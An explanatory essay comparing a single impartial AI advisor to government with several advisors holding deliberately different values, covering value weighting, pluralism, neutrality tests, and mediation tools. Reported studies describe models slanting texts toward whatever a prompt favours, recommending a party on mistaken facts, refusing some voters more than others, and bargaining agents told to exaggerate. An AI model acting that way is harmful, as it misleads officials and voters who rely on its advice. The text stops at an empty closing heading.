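# One Impartial AI Advisor or Several with Different Values

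## What exactly is being compared?

An AI advisor to government is a computer system that recommends a course of action to a public official or body. Today it is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Some governments have begun to give such systems a formal seat beside ministers. A government could use an impartial advisor, which is a single system meant to favour no party, group or contested value. It could instead use plural advisors, which are several systems with deliberately different priorities that all advise on the same decision. In both designs, the person or body that receives the advice, called the decision-maker, makes the choice.

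The designs differ in how they handle values. Most public projects promote some values, such as prosperity, equality or the environment, more than others. To rank projects, an advisor therefore needs a value weighting, which is the relative importance it gives to each value. UNEP-CCC's *Identifying and prioritising* (2019), a guide to comparing climate technologies, describes weighting as the step in which analysts give each criterion a number for its importance relative to the others. Analysts usually score every option on every value, multiply each score by that value's weight, and add the results for each option.

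Suppose a city can build a rail link, social housing on open land or a wetland park. The rail link scores 10 out of 10 for prosperity, 0 for equality and 6 for the environment. The housing scores 7, 10 and 0, and the park scores 0, 5 and 10. An impartial advisor that weights the three values equally recommends the housing, because its average score is 5.67, compared with 5.33 for the rail link and 5.00 for the park.

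Each of three advisors puts a weight of 0.8 on a different value and 0.1 on each of the other two. The prosperity advisor scores the rail link at 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.6, the housing at 0.8 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.6, and the park at 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5. The other two advisors' scores, calculated the same way, complete the table.

| Advisor | Rail link | Housing | Park | Ranking |
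|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.33 | 5.67 | 5.00 | housing, rail, park |
| Prosperity 0.8 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 1.5 | rail, housing, park |
| Equality 0.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 5.0 | housing, park, rail |
| Environment 0.8 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 8.5 | park, rail, housing |

Less lopsided weights than these can also change the winner. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives an example in which option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. Moving ten percentage points of weight to the criterion on which C does best puts C ahead, by 83 to 82.5.

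According to the same guidance, analysts should not set weights by importance alone. A criterion's weight should reflect both the gap between the best and worst options on that criterion and how much that gap matters. Safety is important in a family car, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should carry little weight in choosing between them. Setting equal weights is therefore also a judgement. In the city, it means that the environmental gap between the park and the housing matters exactly as much as the gap in equality between the housing and the rail link. Somebody has to make that judgement for an impartial advisor as well as for a partisan one.

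Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) use weighted sums of this kind in *Position*, a proposal for building AI systems that represent diverse values, but they concede that many philosophers think some values cannot be traded off at all. Someone who holds that a city must never destroy a wetland, for example, would reject the whole exercise, because they think no benefit could justify the destruction.

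### Advising and governing

An AI governor's output takes effect without a further human choice, while an AI advisor's output goes to a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. The distinction is less sharp than it looks because it depends on what the human does with the output.

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced the problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a debt, and a bank then decided whether to lend. Formally, SCHUFA only supplied information. The court held that the calculation was itself an automated decision under European data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this depended on a finding that the bank refused to lend "in almost all cases" when the score was poor.

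The case concerned loans to individuals. Its reasoning also applies to advice on railways, though its legal test does not automatically do so. If a mayor signs whatever a single system recommends, that system is in effect governing. Three conflicting rankings are harder to approve without thought, because the mayor must at least decide which one to follow.

### Five arrangements

The question "One advisor or several?" is too coarse because it doesn't specify what the decision-maker receives or who resolves conflicts between values. At least five arrangements are worth distinguishing.

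| Arrangement | What the mayor receives | Who or what settles the clash of values |
|---|---|---|
| One system, one answer | "Build the housing" | Whoever set the weights beforehand |
| One system, several views | The case for each project | The mayor |
| Plural advisors reporting to a human | Three rankings from three systems | The mayor |
| AI council | One joint recommendation | A vote or a bargain among the systems |
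| A choice among systems | The ranking of the system in use | Whoever picked the system |

A single system that gives one answer may reflect some people's values and not others'. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system is only ever aligned relative to some person or group, and may serve one well and another badly. Developers commonly train models towards the average of many people's preferences, which in LaCroix's view erases legitimate differences between them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a more elaborate method, which prompts one model to list everyone with a stake in a situation, list the possible actions, and work out what those people would agree to if they bargained under ideal conditions. The model only simulates this bargaining, and the user still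 gets one conclusion.

A single system can also set out several views and leave the choice open. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to give multiple perspectives in its answers. An earlier design, Modular Pluralism, reached a similar result with a base model, a set of models for particular communities and another model to merge their outputs. Answers from the two systems might look identical to a mayor, so counting the models inside a product doesn't reveal much about which arrangement it belongs to.

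Several advisors with different values reporting to a human are the closest equivalent of a cabinet of rivals. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed around needs expressed by United Nations officials. The system creates language model agents that each play a stakeholder with a particular value system, and runs a structured debate between them. It then reports the reasons and likely outcomes for each position, and includes any failure to agree as a finding. The paper calls the system "a deliberation-support tool, not a decision procedure", and warns that its debates are no substitute for consulting the public.

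With several advisors, the person has to weigh their answers, which may be more than some people want to do. *AI as IA* (2025) raises the possibility that people will consult several AI advisors with different goals and ask a moral AI advisor to help weigh the answers. They would then still be using a single impartial advisor, but only after hearing from the others.

An AI council is a group of plural advisors that reach a joint answer themselves, by voting, bargaining or discussion, so the human doesn't do the balancing. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) built a voting version for experiments on child welfare and housing policy. Three agents argue for one option each. Seven others, with assigned priorities such as security or simplicity, read the debate and rank the options separately. Each ranking gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. This scoring system is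 an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several rankings or scores into one decision. The result of combining the city's three rankings depends on which rule is used.

The experiments in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) use bargaining instead. Each agent receives the percentages one person gave to four priorities and argues for them in a group that must settle on a policy. One variant tells the agent to exaggerate. If the person wants a priority at 60% and the draft has it at 40%, the agent should demand 100%. An advisor reporting to a human could exaggerate too, but the human might notice and discount it. In a council, the other agents would have to do that. A council acts as an advisor if someone reviews its joint answer and as a governor if no one does.

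In the last arrangement, different people use different systems, so the systems don't need to produce a joint answer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) contrasts a centralised regime, in which the institution that trains a model builds in one set of values for everyone who uses it, with a "polycentric" one, in which communities and intermediary organisations adapt various models to their own values. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also favours an ecosystem with many sources of authority, and observes that research on pluralism has mostly tried to make a single AI represent diverse views. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) offers a decent argument for letting people choose their own system, citing earlier work which suggests that people may cluster around several consensuses, so that one overall consensus might represent nobody.

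This works best where decisions can be made separately. For example, ten cities can adopt ten systems and build ten different things. But when one city can build only one project, choosing the system comes close to choosing the project, because the prosperity advisor would favor the rail link. Variety between jurisdictions also doesn't guarantee variety within them. *Positive Alignment* gives the example of China, where the law requires generative AI to conform to core socialist values.

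### Three kinds of pluralism

Much of the research on these designs uses terms from Sorensen and colleagues, who distinguish three ways an AI system can be pluralistic. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

A system has Overton pluralism if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Asked about car-free streets, the system might cover broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and no change. This is the natural standard for one system that lays out several views. It also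 applies to plural advisors as a group, since three advisors may together leave out a position that many residents hold. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that a voice missing from the initial list cannot be recovered later. The opposite danger is false balance, where a fringe view gets the same space as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that the models of 2024 were poor at this.

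Under steerable pluralism, a system faithfully follows whatever perspective its user specifies. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it explains that priority and applies it to the streets. Plural advisors and the members of an AI council need this property, because an equality advisor that drifts back to the average view adds nothing. Steerable pluralism also suits a choice among systems. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) finds it the closest match for differences between organisations, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation to a single user as steerable pluralism. Somebody still has to decide which perspectives are permissible, and a broad label such as "rural voters" encourages stereotyping.

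Distributional pluralism means that the system should give each answer as often as some reference population does. If half of residents want broad expansion, about half of its answers should recommend it. Formally, P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), which means the probability that the model gives answer y to question x should roughly match the probability that a person in group g gives it. This is exactly right for simulating a survey but odd for advising a mayor, who would get something like a random draw from the population's answers by asking once. Among the five arrangements, it is probably most useful for choosing the members of an AI council so that the mix of their views matches the public's.

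*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects to matching a council's views to a population's because it is unclear which population should count, existing opinion may reflect inequality and exclusion, and opinion changes. Wu and Bodhwani add that a correct overall figure can hide errors about the groups within it. If 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour a proposal, a model that swaps the two figures still correctly reports 50% support overall. In the same way, a council could match a city as a whole and misrepresent every district in it.

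A single system that gives one answer doesn't fit any of the three very well. A steerable system can give a single answer once somebody has specified the perspective, but that leaves open who specifies it.

Research has also focused on some kinds of pluralism more than others. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they studied and the people they compared models with, counting a paper more than once if it covered several combinations. Of the 38 entries, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and only four Overton. The sample was chosen by strict criteria and doesn't cover all the research, but it suggests that the case for one system laying out several views rests on fewer direct tests than one might expect for such a simple idea.

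### Disagreement about facts and about values

The city's advisors differ only in their weights, but real advisors would also differ about the scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains the American philosopher's version of this distinction, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. Two medical researchers may both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment works. Or they may agree about what each of two treatments would cure but disagree about which disease deserves the limited money. Evidence can settle the first dispute but may not help resolve the second.

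Stevenson thought that most moral disputes contain both kinds of disagreement. A union and a company arguing over wages want different things, and they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen. Suppose a new study raises the environmental score of the city's rail link from 6 to 8. Under equal weights, the link's total becomes 18 / 3 = 6.00, and the impartial advisor switches from housing to rail. The other three advisors keep their rankings. So a dispute that looks like one about values may depend on a traffic forecast, and a correction that changes one advisor's recommendation may not change another's.

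The separation between factual and value judgements is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the best-known argument against it, from the philosopher Richard Rudner. No hypothesis is ever certain, so anyone who accepts one must judge how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, someone deciding whether to declare a drug safe must weigh possible deaths from side effects against possible deaths among patients who go without it. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide what to accept. That is a sensible rule for an AI advisor, but it does not remove every value judgement. Heather Douglas found such judgements earlier in the research process in studies of dioxin and cancer, including in how researchers classified ambiguous tissue samples from rats. The housing's score of 10 for equality likewise depends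 on what the scorer means by equality. The distinction still holds as a matter of degree, because better evidence would greatly reduce some disagreements and hardly affect others.

The distinction between questions of fact and questions of value matters most when interpreting agreement. If several advisors agree on a factual question, that is some reason to believe them, unless they have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same questions. On a question of values, agreement among systems built to disagree may be a malfunction. Sela argues that researchers who test debates between language models on factual or mathematical problems treat convergence as success, but that in a policy debate it can hide the trade-offs the decision-maker needs to see. Much of the evidence on rival advisors, including a good deal of the work on courts, concerns questions with a right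 answer, so it bears on whether competition would produce better scores for the rail link and much less on the weights.

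## Can a single AI advisor be impartial?

One argument for a single AI advisor is that human officials respond to risks inconsistently. In the 1990s, outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines. Governments enforced nothing similar against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, although those diseases sickened and killed more people. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) uses this contrast to show that people, including politicians, react more strongly to sudden and unfamiliar dangers than to familiar ones. An advisor that applied the same criteria about lives and liberty to every disease would have exposed the inconsistency. Several advisors with different values might not have, because a frightened minister could have followed whichever one favoured sending soldiers.

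Opponents may also find a common advisor easier to trust. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) borrow from conflict mediation the idea that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides. They would rather have one AI source of information that everyone trusts than several conflicting sources, each with its own hostile following. They accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy, and they want several broadly trusted models rather than exactly one. But a cabinet in which each minister quotes a different AI is close to the situation they want to avoid. And if the advisor really takes no side, politicians, whom voters can remove, still choose between values.

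All of this depends on whether a system can be impartial, and in what sense.

### The ideal observer and the artificial moral advisor

The American philosopher Roderick Firth described a perfectly impartial judge to explain what moral statements mean. According to his ideal observer theory, calling an act right means roughly that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture and use all those facts at once, has no personal stake, is free of passion, judges consistently, and is otherwise like a normal human being. Firth had to give the observer all the facts, not only the morally relevant ones, because a rule about which facts are relevant would have relied on the idea of morality he was trying to define.

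No human being fits Firth's description of an ideal observer, as his critics pointed out. Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that would come closer, called an artificial moral advisor. It has no emotions or stake of its own, and it gives the same advice whenever the principles and circumstances are the same. But it relies on the user's own principles to pick out the facts that matter. If a user who cares about animal welfare asks for a restaurant, it recommends one that avoids intensively farmed meat. Users who can't state any principles can answer questions about particular cases, and the software works out rules from their answers. Every recommendation therefore has the form "if these are your principles, then do this".

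A mayor could use such an advisor to choose between the city's three projects by entering her own weights. It is impartial in the sense that it would serve any mayor equally well. But a cabinet would have to agree on the weights before using it. If each minister entered their own, the cabinet would have several advisors with different values. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine Catholic and utilitarian versions, which experts in each outlook would help program.

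They don't want the software to serve every principle, however, because a psychopath could use it too. They suggest consulting a panel of moral experts on "moral filters", such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal. They admit that killing and stealing are sometimes justified, but consider such cases very rare. Such cases are not so rare in government, where defence ministers decide when to kill and some citizens regard taxation as theft. The panel would have to make political judgements to write filters fine enough for a government.

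### Several interlocutors instead of one

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, reject the idea of AI as an oracle that reliably gives the right answers to moral problems. They argue that this idea presumes people already know many things they are still working out. They think this is a problem even for more modest systems that only assist human judgement. They propose instead a set of AI interlocutors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition, to act as mentors. The person would still do the moral thinking, and no single tradition would dominate.

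The artificial moral advisor takes the user's principles as an input and doesn't determine which principles are right, so it is not an oracle. The objection still partly applies to it, because users may not yet know what they value. A mayor, for example, may not know how much a wetland matters to her until somebody has defended it.

The best reply is that a single advisor can also lead users to question their values. In an example from Giubilini and Savulescu, a person wants to be altruistic in a utilitarian way, doing as much good as possible for everyone impartially, and learns from the software that this means giving away half their income. They may settle on giving a third, or decide that they are not utilitarians after all. Philosophers call this adjustment between principles and judgements about cases a search for reflective equilibrium. The software could also suggest values that the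 user had not considered. One system might then represent every tradition in the conversation that Volkman and Gabriels want, though it is unclear whether it would argue for each as well as a specialist would.

Their proposal also has a different purpose from a government advisor's. Talking to several mentors may make a mayor wiser over the years, but the council votes on the site this month, and residents who share none of the mentors' traditions need to be able to check the reasons for the decision.

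### A definition that researchers can test

Government buyers have begun to demand neutral AI, so developers need a measurable standard of neutrality. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, rejects two obvious candidates. A system trained never to change anyone's political opinions would have to hide good arguments or lie, and one that states only true facts can still mislead by including some and omitting others.

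Stray proposes "maximum equal approval" instead. On a controversial question, the system should give an answer that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible.

Stray and colleagues later put the idea formally. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval that two opposing groups give to answer y. Remove every answer that some other answer beats with one group without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P, and the neutral answer is:

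y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

It is the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval. Suppose residents ask whether the city should build housing on its open land, and a survey produces these invented figures for four possible answers.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the housing | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Gives both sides but leans towards the housing | 75% | 60% | 15 |
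| Gives both sides equal space | 68% | 66% | 2 |
| Declines to answer | 45% | 45% | 0 |

Declining to answer has the smallest gap, but it is not on the frontier because both groups prefer the equal-space answer. The other three answers are on the frontier, and the rule selects the equal-space answer. If the two groups are the same size, the leaning answer has slightly higher average approval, at 67.5% against 67%. Its advantage grows if supporters outnumber opponents. Maximum equal approval ignores this because it gives both sides equal weight, whatever their size.

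That protects minorities, but it can sacrifice a lot of approval on one side for a small gain on the other. Suppose someone wrote a fifth answer that 90% of supporters and 65% of opponents approved of. The rule would still choose the equal-space answer, whose approval is 22 points lower among supporters and only one point higher among opponents. Stray and colleagues note that a different formula could make approval proportional to the size of each side. Somebody also has to decide what the sides are, which is easy for housing and much harder for a national budget.

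### Why neutrality is a matter of degree

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no system can be fully neutral. Moderate views are political views too, taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger, and neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because developers train models on text and ratings from people who have opinions, and a model that is neutral on average may still give a biased answer in a particular case. But Fisher and colleagues agree with the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality comes in degrees, so they think it is worth approximating.

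They describe eight ways to do so. In a single answer, a system can refuse, sidestep the question, set out all the reasonable views, or take a side and label its slant. Across all its answers, it can treat every user alike, mirror each user's own views, or come with a public account of its biases. Across the whole market, many systems with different biases can balance one another if people know their biases and consult more than one system. The artificial moral advisor mirrors its user, while plural advisors apply the idea of a balanced market inside one government.

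Each method has a drawback. Refusal is fair and safe but unhelpful. Setting out many views can overload the reader or create false balance. Even sidestepping the question can suggest a view. If someone asks what share of the budget schools should get, replying that they now get 30% may sound like endorsing 30%.

Developers also have to decide which questions are open. Fisher and colleagues thought statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights deserved a direct answer, but when they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, about such statements, it set out several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. Many readers will agree with the researchers, but governments that dispute some of those rights would not.

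### Testing the models

AI companies mostly test whether a model treats opposing requests the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether models engage with opposing viewpoints in equal depth and quality. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

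Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was pleasant and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts an evasive answer as fair.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, and signs of bias in fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses. The second figure is low partly because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. According to MediaPost, OpenAI acknowledged that even its own reference answers do not score zero for bias. The Decoder reports that OpenAI developed the test mainly for English and for American politics. OpenAI has since released newer models.

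Stray and colleagues instead had people rate AI answers to 200 questions from Reddit on 20 divisive American issues. Each question had eight answers. Five were the default answers of different models. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write the other three, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each perspective. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

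| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, written for conservatives | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for liberals | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other answer did so on more than 15%. On average, people's approval of it was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side, though on abortion it was 26% lower among conservatives. Grok's default answers had almost no average gap in approval between liberals and conservatives, but neither group approved of them very much. The answers leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others, and these leans offset each other in the average.

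This is the best evidence that one system can satisfy both sides, but the balanced answers only described a dispute and recommended nothing. They ended by acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. A resident who approves of a fair summary of the arguments about housing may feel differently about an advisor that then tells the mayor to build the housing.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and policy briefs, and worded each combination in neutral, favourable and unfavourable ways. The models produced 148,302 texts, of which 146,350 were usable. Another model classified each text on a five-point scale from wholly for to wholly against the proposal. The researchers had not finished checking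 these classifications by hand when they published.

With neutral wording, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only nine, and wrote mostly one-sided supportive texts on 50. No model wrote mostly critical texts on any proposal. Apart from Grok, the models on average supported both adding a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although Swedish conservatives tend to oppose the first and favour the second.

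So the models seem to have agreed with whatever proposal they were given. Some of the prompts invited this. One of the "neutral" prompts, for example, asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. When the prompt called a proposal a bad idea, every model argued against it at least 97% of the time. An official who asks for a briefing on building the housing may therefore get a more favorable account of housing than one who asks for a briefing on the park. In a single-advisor system, whoever drafts the questions has considerable influence over the advice.

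### Recommending a party

Asking a model for a recommendation is a harder test of impartiality than asking it for an essay. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) ran such a test in the week before Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026. They invented voters who differed in gender, region and opinions, and made 36,300 requests asking five models with web search which of eleven parties each voter should support.

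When the voter stated no opinion, the models showed no shared left-wing bias, and three of the five recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41% to 50% of cases. When the voter held a left-wing opinion, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party. For example, opposing a constitutional amendment raised the probability of that recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, although two other left-wing parties also opposed the amendment.

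Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the sources the models could read. The Communist Party runs an open website with its own newspaper, while Japan's major news outlets block the programs that collect pages for AI systems. The party's site was among the most cited sources, and the models sometimes classified party pages as news media. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026), a summary of the study, recommends that election commissions publish comparable, machine-readable data on what each party stands for.

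But the study's supplementary tests weaken this explanation. After the election, the researchers repeated the experiment with web search turned off, and the pattern persisted. For GPT-5.4, left-wing opinions raised the probability of a Communist recommendation by 56 points with search and 60 without. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 43 and 42. The effect weakened substantially without search in two of the older models, so live sources matter for some systems. The party's open website may have influenced the other models through their training data, but the experiments can't show whether it did.

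Some of the recommendations were mistaken. The Communist Party told the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* that it neither favoured nor opposed closer relations with China, while the Social Democratic Party was in favour. Yet a left-leaning opinion on China made GPT-5 Mini 60 points more likely to recommend the Communists, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 42 points more likely. An advisor can evidently favour a party by getting the facts wrong, even if it doesn't prefer that party's values. A ministry's advisor could favour a lobby in the same way if the lobby's reports were free to read and independent research was behind a paywall.

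Refusing to answer does not reliably make an advisor impartial either, because it may refuse some voters more often than others. GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party for 21.1% of right-leaning requests and 16.4% of left-leaning ones. The rate was 37.9% for requests from voters with a right-leaning opinion on foreign workers.

### Is the political centre neutral?

In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a Chalmers University of Technology press release on the Swedish study, Bruinsma says the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics. The measurements support this only weakly. Bruinsma and colleagues placed models and parties on a scale from −2 to +2 for each proposal and averaged the distances between them. The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, at average distances from 1.45 to 1.52, but no model was significantly closer to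 one party than to another.

The scale explains some of this. The parties' positions were always −2, −1, 1 or 2, never zero. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts on every topic would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party took the mildest positions. All the distances in the study fall within that range.

A score near the middle can also come from opposite positions that cancel out. Asked about a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 25 balanced ones and 37 against, which gave it a mildly negative average of −0.46. Of the eight Swedish parties, three were completely in favour, four completely against and one somewhat against. Grok's average is closer to the centre than any party's position, but it doesn't represent a typical Grok text or the view of most of the parties.

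Even a model that really held centrist views would not be impartial, because its advice would change whenever the parties moved, even with no new evidence about what works. In the city example, the advisor with equal weights is about as central as possible, yet each of the three projects it might recommend is the last choice of one of the other advisors. An impartial advisor could describe all three projects fairly or say which one follows from the mayor's weights, but it can't recommend one on its own authority without favouring somebody's values.

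Balanced wording does not guarantee equal approval. OpenAI's model wrote the most balanced texts in Sweden, but in the American survey the default answers of an OpenAI model had the widest gap in approval between liberals and conservatives. These results don't contradict each other, because the countries, model versions and tasks differed. Still, a government that bought the system because of the Swedish result might find that liberals and conservatives in the United States don't approve of its answers equally.

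### The Habermas Machine

A single system can also look for common ground among people who disagree, instead of taking a position between them. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that a divided group might endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question of public policy. A language model drafts several group statements from these opinions, and another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

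In experiments in Britain, participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups also tended to be less divided afterwards. The successful statements respected the majority's position but also included dissenting views. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

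A margin of 56 to 44 is modest, but a machine that only matched human mediators would still be useful, because it could serve many groups at once. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues ask whether such systems could make it easier to combine mass participation, political equality and serious discussion, a familiar problem in democratic theory.

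The design avoids one difficulty of the impartial advisor, because the values come from the group's members and nobody has to set weights beforehand. But its neutrality depends on who is in the group and on the voting rule, which, unlike maximum equal approval, doesn't require the two sides to be equally satisfied. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group that believes a bad traffic forecast will get a well-written statement based on it. And agreement on a statement may leave the decision open. Residents split between the housing and the park might all endorse a text saying that the city needs both affordable homes and wild places, but that wouldn't tell the mayor which to put on the only site.

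## How are AI advisors given different values, and do they stay different?

A mayor who needs a recommendation rather than a statement of common ground could consult three AI advisors, one each for prosperity, equality and the environment. Giving each advisor a value weighting is easier than showing that the weighting controls its advice. The hardest task is building advisors that don't all make the same factual mistakes.

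### A written profile or a community's texts

The easiest method is to put the values in the prompt, the text that a model receives along with the user's question. The prosperity advisor's profile could state its weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, define each value and explain how to treat uncertain evidence. An official can write the profile in an afternoon without training a model, residents can read it, and a new mayor can change it the same day.

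If the profile contains numbers, its author can calculate how the advisor should rank the options and check its answers against that ranking. Given the city's scores, the prosperity advisor should put the rail link first, and it should switch to the housing if someone swaps the weights on prosperity and equality. A profile in words, such as "economic growth matters far more than wildlife", can't be checked this way, so testers have to compare the advisor's answers with survey answers from people who hold those values, or ask such people whether the advisor represents them.

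Another method is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a collection of texts so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. Developers choose the texts instead of writing the values down. For example, they might train an environment advisor on reports from conservation groups. They have to assemble the texts and pay for a training run for each advisor, then repeat the run when a better base model comes out. LoRA lowers the cost by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The usual test is again to compare the advisor's answers with surveys of the community.

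Fine-tuning has two drawbacks for a government. The people who publish texts may not be typical of their community, and texts contain factual beliefs as well as values. If the conservation groups all rely on a pessimistic traffic forecast, the environment advisor will probably adopt it. The mayor then can't tell whether the advisor opposes the rail link because of its values or because of the forecast.

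### One model with adjustable weights

Developers can also train a single model that takes the weights as an input. They write it as a policy π(y | x, w), the probability that the model gives answer y to question x when the weights are w. In each round of training, a program draws a question and a random set of weights, and the model produces an answer. Separate reward models, one for each value, then score the answer. The program combines their scores using the weights it drew:

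R(x, y, w) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + w₃r₃(x, y)

Training then adjusts the model so that, given a set of weights, it is more likely to produce answers that score highly under them. After training, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) produce a prosperity advisor and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) an equality advisor. The developers pay for the reward models and one long training run, after which a new advisor costs almost nothing. To test the result, they can raise one weight in small steps and check that the answers' score on that value never falls. But reward models score the text of an answer, not the effects of what it recommends. An answer might earn a high score for equality by discussing poor districts at length and still recommend the rail link.

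Weighted sums also have limits, as Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. A high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another, and some reasonable compromises can never win. Suppose only prosperity and the environment matter, and three projects score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme projects gets at least 5 and the compromise gets 4. A mayor who refuses to accept a zero on either value would choose the compromise, but no advisor that uses a weighted sum would recommend it. Bao and colleagues therefore want hard constraints for some values, such as first excluding any project that would destroy a wetland and then weighing the rest.

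For decisions with numerical scores, a simpler option is to have one model score the projects and then apply three sets of weights to the scores in a spreadsheet. The weights then have exactly the effect the government intended, but all three "advisors" depend on the same scores.

### Modular Pluralism

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) combined a large base model with six smaller ones, which were copies of a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each of these community models comments on the user's question. The base model can then summarise all the comments (Overton pluralism) or answer using the one that best fits a requested perspective (steerable pluralism). It can also produce a separate set of answer probabilities from each comment, which the system averages, weighted by each community's share of the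 population (distributional pluralism).

The base model needs no retraining, so it can be a commercial product, and developers can add a missing community later by training one more small model. But answering each question requires up to seven models instead of one.

The researchers tested the system mainly on Llama 2 13B and ChatGPT. Its summaries covered more of the relevant values than the strongest alternative did, by 28% with Llama 2 13B and 50% with ChatGPT. In another test, the system had to predict the most common survey answer of an American group, such as members of one party or religion. With ChatGPT as the base model, it was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for ChatGPT alone.

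The study also compared the system with prompting, but the prompt was a short, general instruction to reflect diverse values. A 2026 model given a detailed profile would be a much stronger baseline. Newer work now mostly uses *Modular Pluralism* as a point of comparison, as *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) does.

### How well do models keep to assigned values?

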